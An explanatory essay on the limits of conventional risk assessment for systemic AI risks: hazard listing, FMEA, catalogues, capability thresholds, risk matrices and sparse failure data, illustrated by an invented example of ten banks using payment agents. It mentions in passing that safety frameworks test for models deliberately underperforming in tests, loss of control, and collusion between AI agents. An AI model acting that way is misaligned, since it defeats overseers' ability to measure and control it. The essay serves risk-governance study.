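# Why risk-assessment models struggle with interconnected, novel AI-driven systemic risks

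## What risk assessment does and what makes an AI risk systemic

Risk assessment works out what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers use it for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and banking supervisors have their own versions. In the last few years, legislators and standards bodies have begun to ask companies that build AI for it too. Most methods are forms of conventional risk assessment, which splits a system into parts or events, scores each one, and combines the scores. This works well when the parts fail separately, have failed before, and fail for reasons that are easy to trace.

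Some of the harms that researchers expect from AI are hard to assess this way. Hundreds of products can depend on the same model, so one fault can affect them all at once. The model may be only a few months old. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to establish how much of the damage AI caused.

### The standard sequence

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization guideline commonly known as ISO 31000, gives the most general account of the procedure. It divides assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, assessors list the hazards, which are any conditions or sources that can lead to harm, and the events that could follow from each. In analysis, they estimate how likely those events are and how severe the harm would be. In evaluation, they compare the result with a criterion they set in advance and decide whether to accept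 the risk or reduce it.

The criterion can be precise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly do without such numbers. Their safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance (at helping with a cyberattack, for example) that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold captures whether a harm is possible. It leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who is trying to attack.

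Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put the content of these steps into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An answer to the first question is a risk scenario, a described path from a hazard to a harm. Attach a probability and a measure of damage to the scenario and the result is a triplet. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

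R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. This keeps hazard and risk apart. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it. Crossing it in a rowboat is a large risk and crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth a small one, because the liner is a safeguard against the same hazard.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives a simpler definition that is also widely used. It defines risk as probability times consequence, which yields a single figure, such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and the difference matters a good deal for systemic risk. A certain loss of €1 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €1 billion both average €1 million a year, but only the €1 billion loss is likely to bring down a bank. Kaplan and Garrick instead represent risk as a curve, which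 looks quite different for these two cases. Each point on the curve gives the chance of damage at least that large, calculated by ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst.

The weak point of a risk assessment is its list of scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and worried about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category, "other", for every scenario not on the list. Assessors can then estimate the probability of this category, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching, so it is very weak for an AI model released last month compared with a type of reactor that has operated for decades.

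Kaplan and Garrick also replied that the list of risk scenarios is incomplete for every alternative to nuclear power too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to choose one over another. That seems right, but some lists may be more incomplete than others, and a newer technology will usually have a larger "other" category of unlisted scenarios.

### From bank runs to AI models

The three questions apply to a ladder as well as to a banking system. Systemic risk is a narrower idea, the risk of harm to a whole system, such as finance or public information, and not only to one user or firm. The idea comes from finance. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it from the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures spread across the financial system, through the economics literature of the 1980s and 1990s, to the regulation that followed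 the 2008 crash. One of the most cited definitions, by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott, is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts".

In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board gave the G20 governments a definition of systemic risk for policy use, which *Systemically Important Banks* reproduces. It is the risk that an impairment of all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services, with the potential for serious damage to the real economy. BIS's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*, which presents the same 2009 work, warns that assessments of systemic importance involve a high degree of judgment and vary with time and circumstances. For example, a bank whose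 failure would have little effect in a calm year may matter a great deal in a crisis.

European legislators then took the term into digital law, twice and in two different ways. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has no definition of systemic risk. It has a list of risks that very large platforms must assess: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and civic debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does have a definition, in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official page of the Act's definitions. It sets three conditions:

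- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, that is, from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

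The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition unchanged, though it changed one neighbouring definition and added two more.

The Act's first condition departs from the financial definitions, which locate systemic risk in the connections between institutions. The Act instead ties it to what a single class of model can do. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a less advanced model can also cause widespread harm if enough people depend on it. Oddly, an older model can also drop out of the category when a better one appears, even if nothing about its use has changed. Hacker and colleagues accept that a threshold is practical, since it spares small companies and lets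 everyone know in advance who has obligations. But they argue that it belongs in a separate rule about who must act on the risk, rather than in the definition of the risk, and this seems hard to dispute.

Their own proposal draws four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and complexity science. The first is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which is damage beyond the sum of what individuals suffer, as when the public stops trusting its sources of information. The third is irreversibility. The fourth is complexity, meaning that connected parts interact, so one failure can trigger others and nobody can fully predict the outcome from the parts. They set no thresholds for any of these criteria.

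They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model, so one fault reaches them all | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together |
| Several models | Different models fail in step because they share training data or design | Financial firms' models all react alike and amplify market swings |
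| Model and platform | A platform spreads a model's output or feeds it back | Grok, the AI model on the platform X, produces sexual images of people without their consent |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into high-stakes decisions | Predictive policing carries past bias into the allocation of police |

### A clear case and a contested one

An AI model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is a clear example of a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the EU's 2025 guidance for companies that build general-purpose AI models, lists it as one of four specified systemic risks, along with loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The capability clearly threatens public safety, and it can spread along the value chain because products built on the model may inherit it.

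Even here the word "specific" takes some work. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of it:

- The *category* of harm must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Help with weapons then fails the test, because older models offer some of it too.
- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with weapons passes if those models give an attacker significantly more assistance than older ones do.
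- The capability behind the risk must be present in the most advanced models, though other models may have it as well. Help with weapons passes easily, and so does a great deal else.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading and conclude, from the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines, that the second is the law.

This clear case need not be systemic in the financial sense. One person with one model and a chemical weapon could kill many people without any failure passing from one institution to another, though a contagious pathogen would be different. The case is clear in law because of the model's capability and the severity of the harm.

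Whether hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, count as a systemic risk is contested. On the second reading, they are hard to include because error rates tend to fall as models improve, and a risk that shrinks as models advance is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the legal test depends on the direction of the trend. A counterargument is that better models make fewer errors but phrase them more convincingly, so people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves "a narrow road" to recognition under the Act, at best.

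The result is different under their own four criteria. A single false statement is not a systemic risk, even one as grave as ChatGPT's linking of a Norwegian man to child murder, but hallucinations become systemic once they are common enough to erode trust in shared information. The Digital Services Act requires a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to consider the false statements of a model that it builds into its service, but the law does not cover the same model on its own.

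The four criteria have no cut-off values, so it is difficult to see which large-scale harm would fail them. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and all three qualify as systemic. The environmental case shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. Hacker and colleagues count AI's energy and water consumption. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental effects, notes that "systemic environmental risk" has no established definition and proposes one that emphasises interactions between AI, society and ecosystems more than direct resource use. The criteria are probably more useful as a list of things to look for than as a test for ruling risks out.

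### Interconnection, novelty and weak attribution

Three properties cause most of the difficulty in assessing systemic risks, and classifying a risk as systemic does not explain that difficulty. Each property interferes with a different step of the assessment. They often occur together in AI, but each can occur without the others.

The parts of a system are interconnected when they share something, such as a supplier, or when one part's failure can spread to others. Separate risk scores for the parts then no longer add up to the risk of the whole. Interconnected risks need not be new. The bank runs of the 1930s were interconnected, and their cause was fairly well understood. Work on AI tends to leave out the connections. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) find in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that research frequently treats individual dimensions of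 risk in isolation, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most evaluations test one model by itself. Tools for describing the connections are at an early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) introduces a notation called Agentology for drawing systems of several AIs. According to the paper, the notation has rules for drawing diagrams (a syntax) but none yet that give them a formal meaning (a semantics).

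Novelty means there is little or no record of the technology in use. It interferes with the earlier steps of an assessment, listing hazards and estimating their likelihood. A new diagnostic model in one clinic can be novel without being connected to other systems. Databases of AI incidents help somewhat, but many depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that they may over-represent incidents that attracted public attention. Many safeguards are as new as the models, which adds to the uncertainty about the risk that remains after they are applied.

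Attribution means establishing how much of an observed harm AI caused, and it is weak when the evidence cannot settle the question. Suppose a bank turns down a loan after both a model and a loan officer have reviewed the application. It may be impossible to find out whether the model made the difference, even though discrimination in lending is an old harm and this is a single case at a single bank. Technical aids exist, such as watermarks that link a text or an image to the model that produced it. Ziosi and colleagues list the question of how regulators could use such aids to assign responsibility among the open problems that still lack scientific consensus.

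After an event, weak attribution makes it harder for assessors to check their estimates against what happened. It therefore also prolongs novelty, because growing experience with a technology improves the estimates only if someone can tell which events to count.

### An invented example: ten banks

In an invented example, ten banks screen their payments with AI agents, programs that decide on their own whether to release, hold or block a payment. Seven of the banks use a model from supplier A and three use a model from supplier B. Each bank's system has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops the bank's payments. The banks also lend to one another, so a bank that cannot pay leaves others short of cash.

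In a conventional assessment, each of these banks lists the fault as a hazard, gives it an annual probability of 1%, estimates the cost of an interruption, and compares the result with its criterion. A supervisor who adds up the ten assessments gets an expected 0.1 disabled banks per year, or one every ten years. That sum is the same whether the faults occur one at a time or seven at once. Kaplan and Garrick's curve would show the difference, but to draw it the supervisor needs to know how often the faults coincide, which none of the ten assessments includes.

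A bank that does not know which supplier other banks use is like the man in Kaplan and Garrick's example. Asked whether it was risky to reach into his mailbox, he would have said "of course not", because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

This example has all three properties. The banks are connected through shared suppliers and through loans to each other. The agents are new, so in a real case the 1% would be little better than a guess. If a bank misses a payment, the cause might be the agent, an employee who overrode it, or another bank that failed to repay a loan.

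By the 2009 definition, the ten banks clearly carry a systemic risk. Under point 65 of the AI Act, whether they do depends on how supplier A's model compares with the best on the market. If the seven banks had chosen an older, cheaper model with the same faults and made the same loans, the risk would probably fall outside the Act's definition.

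## Finding hazards that are not yet on any list

Each of the ten banks listed one hazard, a fault in its payment agent. A real bank would need a longer list. Assessors mostly find hazards by going through a system's components or by consulting catalogues. AI companies also test their models for a few dangerous capabilities.

### Component by component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest ways to list hazards. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces it to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. NASA used it on Apollo, and it later spread to the car, offshore oil and cosmetics industries. Analysts first list a system's components. For each component, they list its failure modes, the ways it can fail to do what its designers intended, along with the causes and effects of each. Some versions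 also give each failure mode several scores and multiply them into a "risk priority number".

For one of the ten banks, the table might begin like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent | Blocks valid payments | An update changes what the agent treats as suspicious | Customers' payments stop |
| AI agent | Releases a fraudulent payment | The type of fraud is new | The bank loses the money |
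| Data feed | Delivers yesterday's balances | The link to the bank's ledger drops | The agent holds payments that the bank can afford |
| Connection to supplier A | No response | Outage at the supplier | Payments queue up unscreened |
| Employee who reviews held payments | Approves without checking | Too many alerts | Bad payments go out |

The table is useful because its fourth row shows that the bank needs a way to keep paying during an outage, and an analyst who goes through the parts in order is less likely to forget the data feed. But the agent, by far the most complicated part, gets only two short rows, as a simple component would. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI models with a power grid, where engineers can draw the generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Neural networks do not divide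 into parts like these, so it is hard to break the failure "blocks valid payments" down any further.

Now suppose one of the banks pays late one afternoon because a few customers have made unusually large withdrawals. The other banks' agents have instructions to hold payments to any bank that looks short of cash, which is sensible for each bank on its own. They hold their payments to the late bank, which then really is short of cash and pays even later. The other banks' balances fall in turn, more of them look short of cash, and by evening hardly any of the ten is paying any other. Every agent has done what its designers intended, but together they have created a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and, in this case, strengthens itself.

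An FMEA table cannot include this hazard because each row needs a failure mode, and no component failed. The table also covers only one bank's components, while the loop runs through all ten banks. Thomas adds that FMEA covers only one failure at a time, so the table would also omit an accident that needs both a stale data feed and an inattentive reviewer. The row for supplier A is incomplete too, because it leaves out the six other banks that an outage would stop.

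Thomas gives a real example of a part that worked as designed and still contributed to an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but an indicator lamp suggested it was closed, so the operators did not believe the reactor was losing coolant. An FMEA would list the stuck valve but probably leave out the lamp, which met its specification. The example is fair, although Thomas had some reason to stress FMEA's faults. He was introducing a rival method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

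An analyst can add a row for agents that react to one another, but she has to think of the hazard first. Fault trees are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. Thomas says that analysts do the real work in their heads and the tree only documents the result. The same seems true of FMEA. One fault tree he uses as an example, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, includes an alert that never appears and an alert that the air traffic controller takes for a false alarm, but omits an alert that appears and goes unnoticed.

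Some other techniques do more to help people imagine hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Ziosi and colleagues include among the classical methods, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process. A bank's team that applied "more" to "payments held" would come quite close to identifying the feedback loop, if it looked beyond its own bank.

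### Borrowing from a catalogue

Assessors can use a catalogue to start from hazards that other people have already thought of. The best-known one for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository. To compile the first version, researchers retrieved more than 17,000 records, found 43 existing classifications of AI risk, and extracted over 700 risks, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Peter Slattery, who led the project, worried that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews would "develop collective blind spots".

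According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 categories of risk in its first version (August 2024) to over 1,700, sorted into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, in its fourth (December 2025). Many of the entries overlap, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the added categories are not all new hazards.

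The maintainers added a subdomain for multi-agent risks only in April 2025, which is a better sign that the list is unfinished. Its definition, quoted in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), covers conflict and collusion between AI agents as well as "cascading failures". A bank that consulted the repository in 2024 would have found no heading for the feedback loop. It would find one today, so the catalogue does better than FMEA on this point. The bank would still have to work out how the heading applies to its own payments.

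Catalogues are also useful for finding gaps in other lists of risks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) maps the risks that OpenAI's safety framework prioritises for testing onto the repository's 24 subdomains. Any subdomain left empty is one the framework does not prioritise.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared lists of risks with harms that had actually occurred. They collected about 461,000 model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of these had a section on risks, and 96% of the sections were exact duplicates, mostly because developers had left the template's request for details unanswered. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers did mention with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT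 repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. The table gives the share of each source that falls into five of the repository's seven domains:

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
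| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use among developers is large enough to be convincing. The other differences are harder to interpret because the percentages measure how much attention a type of harm gets, and a list needs only one good entry on fraud to cover it. Incident data also tends to underrepresent systemic harms, which Rao and colleagues note take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news, so researchers may be right to give them 18% of their entries. Comparing a list with an incident database can reveal omissions, but a list that covers every recorded incident may still be incomplete.

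Many entries are also too vague to assess. One developer listed the risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Realistic faces could lead to romance scams, fake political endorsements or no harm, so an assessor cannot assign the entry a probability without first turning it into a risk scenario.

Organisations usually record the hazards they have chosen in a risk register, their own reference list. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a register for AI agents and suggests including only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This keeps the register short and keeps out imaginary risks, but it also excludes any hazard too new for anyone to have studied. The register also requires every risk to involve a failure by the agent, outside manipulation, or a malfunctioning tool or resource. The banks' feedback loop involves none of these,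 so the register would exclude it even if research supported it.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks start from a much shorter list. Ziosi and colleagues find that many focus on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research, and on propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. These frameworks are less systematic about where a model is deployed and what it has access to. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly complain that the frameworks overlook interactions between capabilities and between systems. In the banking example, supplier A could test its model against every threshold in its framework and get the same results whether one bank used the model or seven.

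Jackson and colleagues say that capabilities are sources of risk and should not count as risks themselves. In the terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, a high score on a hacking test is evidence that one step in a scenario has become feasible. The probability of the whole scenario also depends on the attackers and the target's defences, and the damage depends mostly on the target. Jackson and colleagues add that a model can make cyberattacks worse by raising the chance that each step succeeds, increasing the number of attacks, enabling new attackers, or helping coordinate the stages. The mix varies by scenario, so two models with the same score can add very different amounts of risk. The risk from a single model can also rise while its score stays the same, for example when a customer connects it to a payment system.

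A low score is more informative. If a model cannot carry out a step, it cannot help an attacker much with it, which is good evidence about the scenarios that depend on that step. But it is hard to be sure that the model cannot do it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that a test can only set a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

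Thresholds are practical because a company can apply them before release without guessing at probabilities. They seem a reasonable way to decide when to add safeguards against a known danger, but they are poorly suited to discovering new dangers because someone has to choose which capabilities to test before testing begins.

### Why the total is only a lower bound

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, deals mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It introduces the completeness problem through probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts assign probabilities to accident scenarios and combine them. PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. This is reasonable for a nuclear reactor, which has one main purpose and a design that specifies what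 each part should do.

People use general-purpose models in ways that the developers never considered and in settings that the developers don't control. Assessors can therefore examine only some of the possible scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when they have examined enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attack techniques, and for loss of control there are no historical cases to start from.

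The expected damage then has two parts, one for the listed scenarios and one for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category:

total = Σ pᵢxᵢ (listed scenarios) + Σ pⱼxⱼ (unlisted scenarios)

where p is again a scenario's probability and x its damage. Assessors can calculate only the first sum. Neither sum can be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the total, as long as the estimates in it are sound and the scenarios do not overlap.

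A lower bound on risk can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Suppose one of the ten banks will accept at most a 2% chance per year that its payments stop. If the listed hazards came to 3%, the bank could reject the agent at once. They actually come to 1%, so the agent is acceptable only if the unlisted hazards add no more than another 1%, which the bank cannot learn from its list.

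Jackson and colleagues accept that such totals are still useful for identifying the most important pathways to harm and for comparing safeguards. They consider them less suitable for setting risk thresholds or for safety assurance, which need an upper bound or a worst case. This view is largely expert judgment, but the arithmetic supports it. The totals are less reliable as lower bounds in practice than in theory. Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving out interactions can also lead assessors to overestimate a risk, and many models assume that attackers improve while defenders do not.

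Assessors could stop looking for hazards when new ones no longer turn up. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well this rule works. It reports an experiment on four products, ranging from a chatbot companion already on the market to an imagined app that connects people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Over three rounds, six AI agents with different attitudes, such as "alarmed" and "enthusiastic", listed the consequences of each product, then the consequences of those. The agents produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product, while experts working without AI produced 7 to 17. The number of distinct items levelled off after about 20 repetitions.

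Seven specialists then reviewed the lists for three of the products and added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told an AI toy about abuse and the school or the police never heard of it. The specialists who reviewed the toy also raised electronic waste. Fröhling and colleagues had tried three language models, and all three almost entirely omitted environmental consequences, so another hundred runs would probably not have turned up electronic waste. The levelling-off meant that this method had stopped producing new items while hazards remained to be found. The main model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and is now old. Newer models would presumably find more, but their output could also level off before they had found every hazard.

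Longer lists also take more work to sort. The specialists rejected some of the risks the agents generated as too generic or too far-fetched, including the idea that chatbots imitating dead relatives would cause a "collapse of social cohesion".

### Indexing hazards by aspects of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can enumerate every way in which AI could cause harm. Their proposal, part of a larger adaptation of PRA to AI, is aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors go through the properties of a system instead of a list of familiar threats. The index has four main categories:

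- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, from recognising patterns to planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about fields such as biology, software vulnerabilities or human psychology.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings through which it can act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are where harm would occur, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

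Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad coverage at the upper levels. The individual hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add the ones that fit their own system.

Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else fixed, imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. In competence–incompetence analysis, they separate harm a system causes by failing at something people want from harm it causes by succeeding at something people do not want. In interaction analysis, they look at pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together than apart.

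An assessor at one of the ten banks might start with an affordance, the agent's authority to hold a payment without approval. She would note that the agent may hold valid payments through incompetence, which the FMEA table already covers. She would also consider competence, since the agent may correctly follow its instructions and hold a payment just when the other bank needs the money most. Turning to the impact domain that includes financial institutions, she might ask what would happen if all ten agents did this on the same afternoon. She would then have found the feedback loop, which requires no component failure and has no precedent. This example makes the method look better than it is, because whoever constructs the example already knows which hazard to find.

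Even so, a better index probably helps with hazards that experts already understand but a particular assessor has overlooked, which Wisakanto and colleagues call "unknown knowns". If an assessor skips an aspect in the index, a reviewer can see the gap, but a reviewer can't tell from a list of favourite scenarios what its author never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately trade depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems the right choice for new systems, although a mediocre answer may not be enough to decide whether to release a model.

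Combinations are a more serious problem. A patient team could work through the 780 pairs in an index of 40 aspects, but the same index has 9,880 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues give one dangerous example, which combines strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. For groups this large, they recommend cataloguing threats that people already know or can think up, rather than trying every combination. This is sensible, but it means assessors fall back on lists for many of the interactions that make AI risks systemic.

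An index also cannot turn the lower bound into an upper bound. For hazards that nobody has conceived of, Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer in the estimate, but no list or index can show how large it should be. The bank's assessor can ask what ten agents would do on the same afternoon, but nine belong to other banks, and she does not know their instructions.

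## Estimating likelihood and severity without a track record

Each of the ten banks put the annual probability of a fault in its payment agent at 1%. Ideally, an assessor estimates this probability from how often similar systems have failed. An agent released this year has hardly any recorded failures, so the assessor has to rely on scores, short tests, the history of other technologies or the opinions of experts.

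### Scores in place of probabilities

Assessors without data often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. They place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, becomes the hazard's rating. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), matrices are attractive because they are simple, everyone understands traffic-light colours, and they seem to have decades of use behind them. Companies assess AI in much the same way. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) says that the scores for likelihood and impact come mainly from intuition and some analysis of how the company uses the system.

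The main flaw in risk matrices is that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as the risk analyst Anthony Cox proved in 2008. Better intuition would not remove this flaw. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through the proof, calls the result "seriously counter-intuitive", but a small example makes it fairly plain. In this example, the size of a risk is its probability times its severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The matrix splits each scale into two bands at 0.5. It colors a hazard red if both values are high, green if both are low, and yellow otherwise.

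| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Size of risk | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | Red |
| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Yellow |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Green |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Yellow |
| E | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Yellow |

Hazard A ranks above B, although B is nearly twice as large. Hazard C ranks below D and E, although C is four times as large as either. The cells are rectangles, but lines of equal risk are curves, so neighbouring cells always contain some risks of the same size. Narrower bands reduce the errors but do not eliminate them.

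Ranking errors occur even when probability and severity are unrelated and evenly spread. They become more frequent when severe hazards tend to be rare, as with C, D and E, and Cox showed that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix's. This is a serious problem because many real lists of hazards follow that pattern. For example, a bank's agent will probably misjudge a small payment every day but very rarely halt all payments.

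A risk matrix can separate a likely disaster from an unlikely nuisance, and a team may learn something by arguing about which cell a risk belongs in. Matrices work worst for systemic risks, which often combine extreme severity with a tiny probability. The lowest likelihood band starts at zero, so an almost impossible catastrophe gets the same colour as one with a chance of, say, 1 in 100, even though no single colour suits both.

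FMEA's risk priority number, usually the product of scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, can similarly give a rare catastrophe the same priority as a frequent nuisance. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used five-point scales for a car's collision-avoidance system, which gives numbers from 1 to 125. On scales like these, a rare catastrophe might score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, and a frequent nuisance that is just as easy to detect would score 1 × 5 × 2 = 10.

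On the occurrence scale Sulaman and colleagues used, a score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%. If the catastrophe costs €1 billion and the nuisance €1,000, the expected losses are €100,000 and €500. The scores tie because they are ordinal, meaning a 5 is higher than a 1 but not necessarily five times as high, and here it stands for a probability 5,000 times as high. Ties are also common, since the 125 combinations of scores produce only 30 different products.

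Even the direction of a scale can distort a risk ranking. Sulaman and colleagues describe a detection score that is highest for causes that existing controls will very probably catch. Multiplying by that score, as they describe, would rank well-guarded failures higher.

Murphy and Matthews want to replace the guesses with 64 factors that an assessor can observe. For example, she would check whether the company has tested for bias and how often biased decisions have occurred, rather than estimate their likelihood. They argue that teams have an incentive to rate risks as manageable, because a high rating may delay a launch. Observable factors, which an auditor can check, should make it harder to understate risks. But the result is still a score, and turning it into a probability such as 1% a year would require a record of failures.

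### What a clean record can show

Tests provide a record of sorts. Suppose supplier A tries its agent on 1,000 payments and finds no failure. If the agent fails with probability p on each payment, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

An AI agent that fails on about 0.3% of payments would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty, so the supplier cannot rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million payments a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it.

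As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. The American aviation criterion of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would therefore take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure to confirm, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Aviation engineers instead combine the failure rates of components that have been measured separately, but a neural network has no such components.

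The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A thousand variations on one type of payment may provide little more evidence than a single test, and fraudsters will look for payments the supplier did not test. Data are even scarcer for annual probabilities. The banks would need about 300 bank-years without a fault to rule out a rate above 1% a year. That would take all ten banks thirty years, or longer if the seven that share a model tend to fail together.

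Severity is also hard to estimate from a short record. A loss that occurs on average once in 1,000 years has about a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of being absent from a 50-year record. Suppose this loss would cost €10 billion, and all the ordinary losses together average €1 million a year. The true average is then €11 million a year, and no 50-year record gives an estimate close to it. A record without the large loss gives €1 million a year, one-eleventh of the true average. A record with one such loss gives €201 million a year, about eighteen times the true average.

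Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when the largest events are rare but make up much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, the worst 1% of losses account for about 66% of the total in the long run. Under an exponential distribution, a common model for losses without a heavy tail, they account for about 6%. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and a longer record never settles on a value.

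Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow such a distribution. They plausibly could when many customers use the same model, because a fault in it can cause a small loss for one customer or large losses for all of them.

### Data that go out of date

An insurer can use old data on house fires because houses still burn in much the same way, but AI models change within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation METR, measures progress by the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

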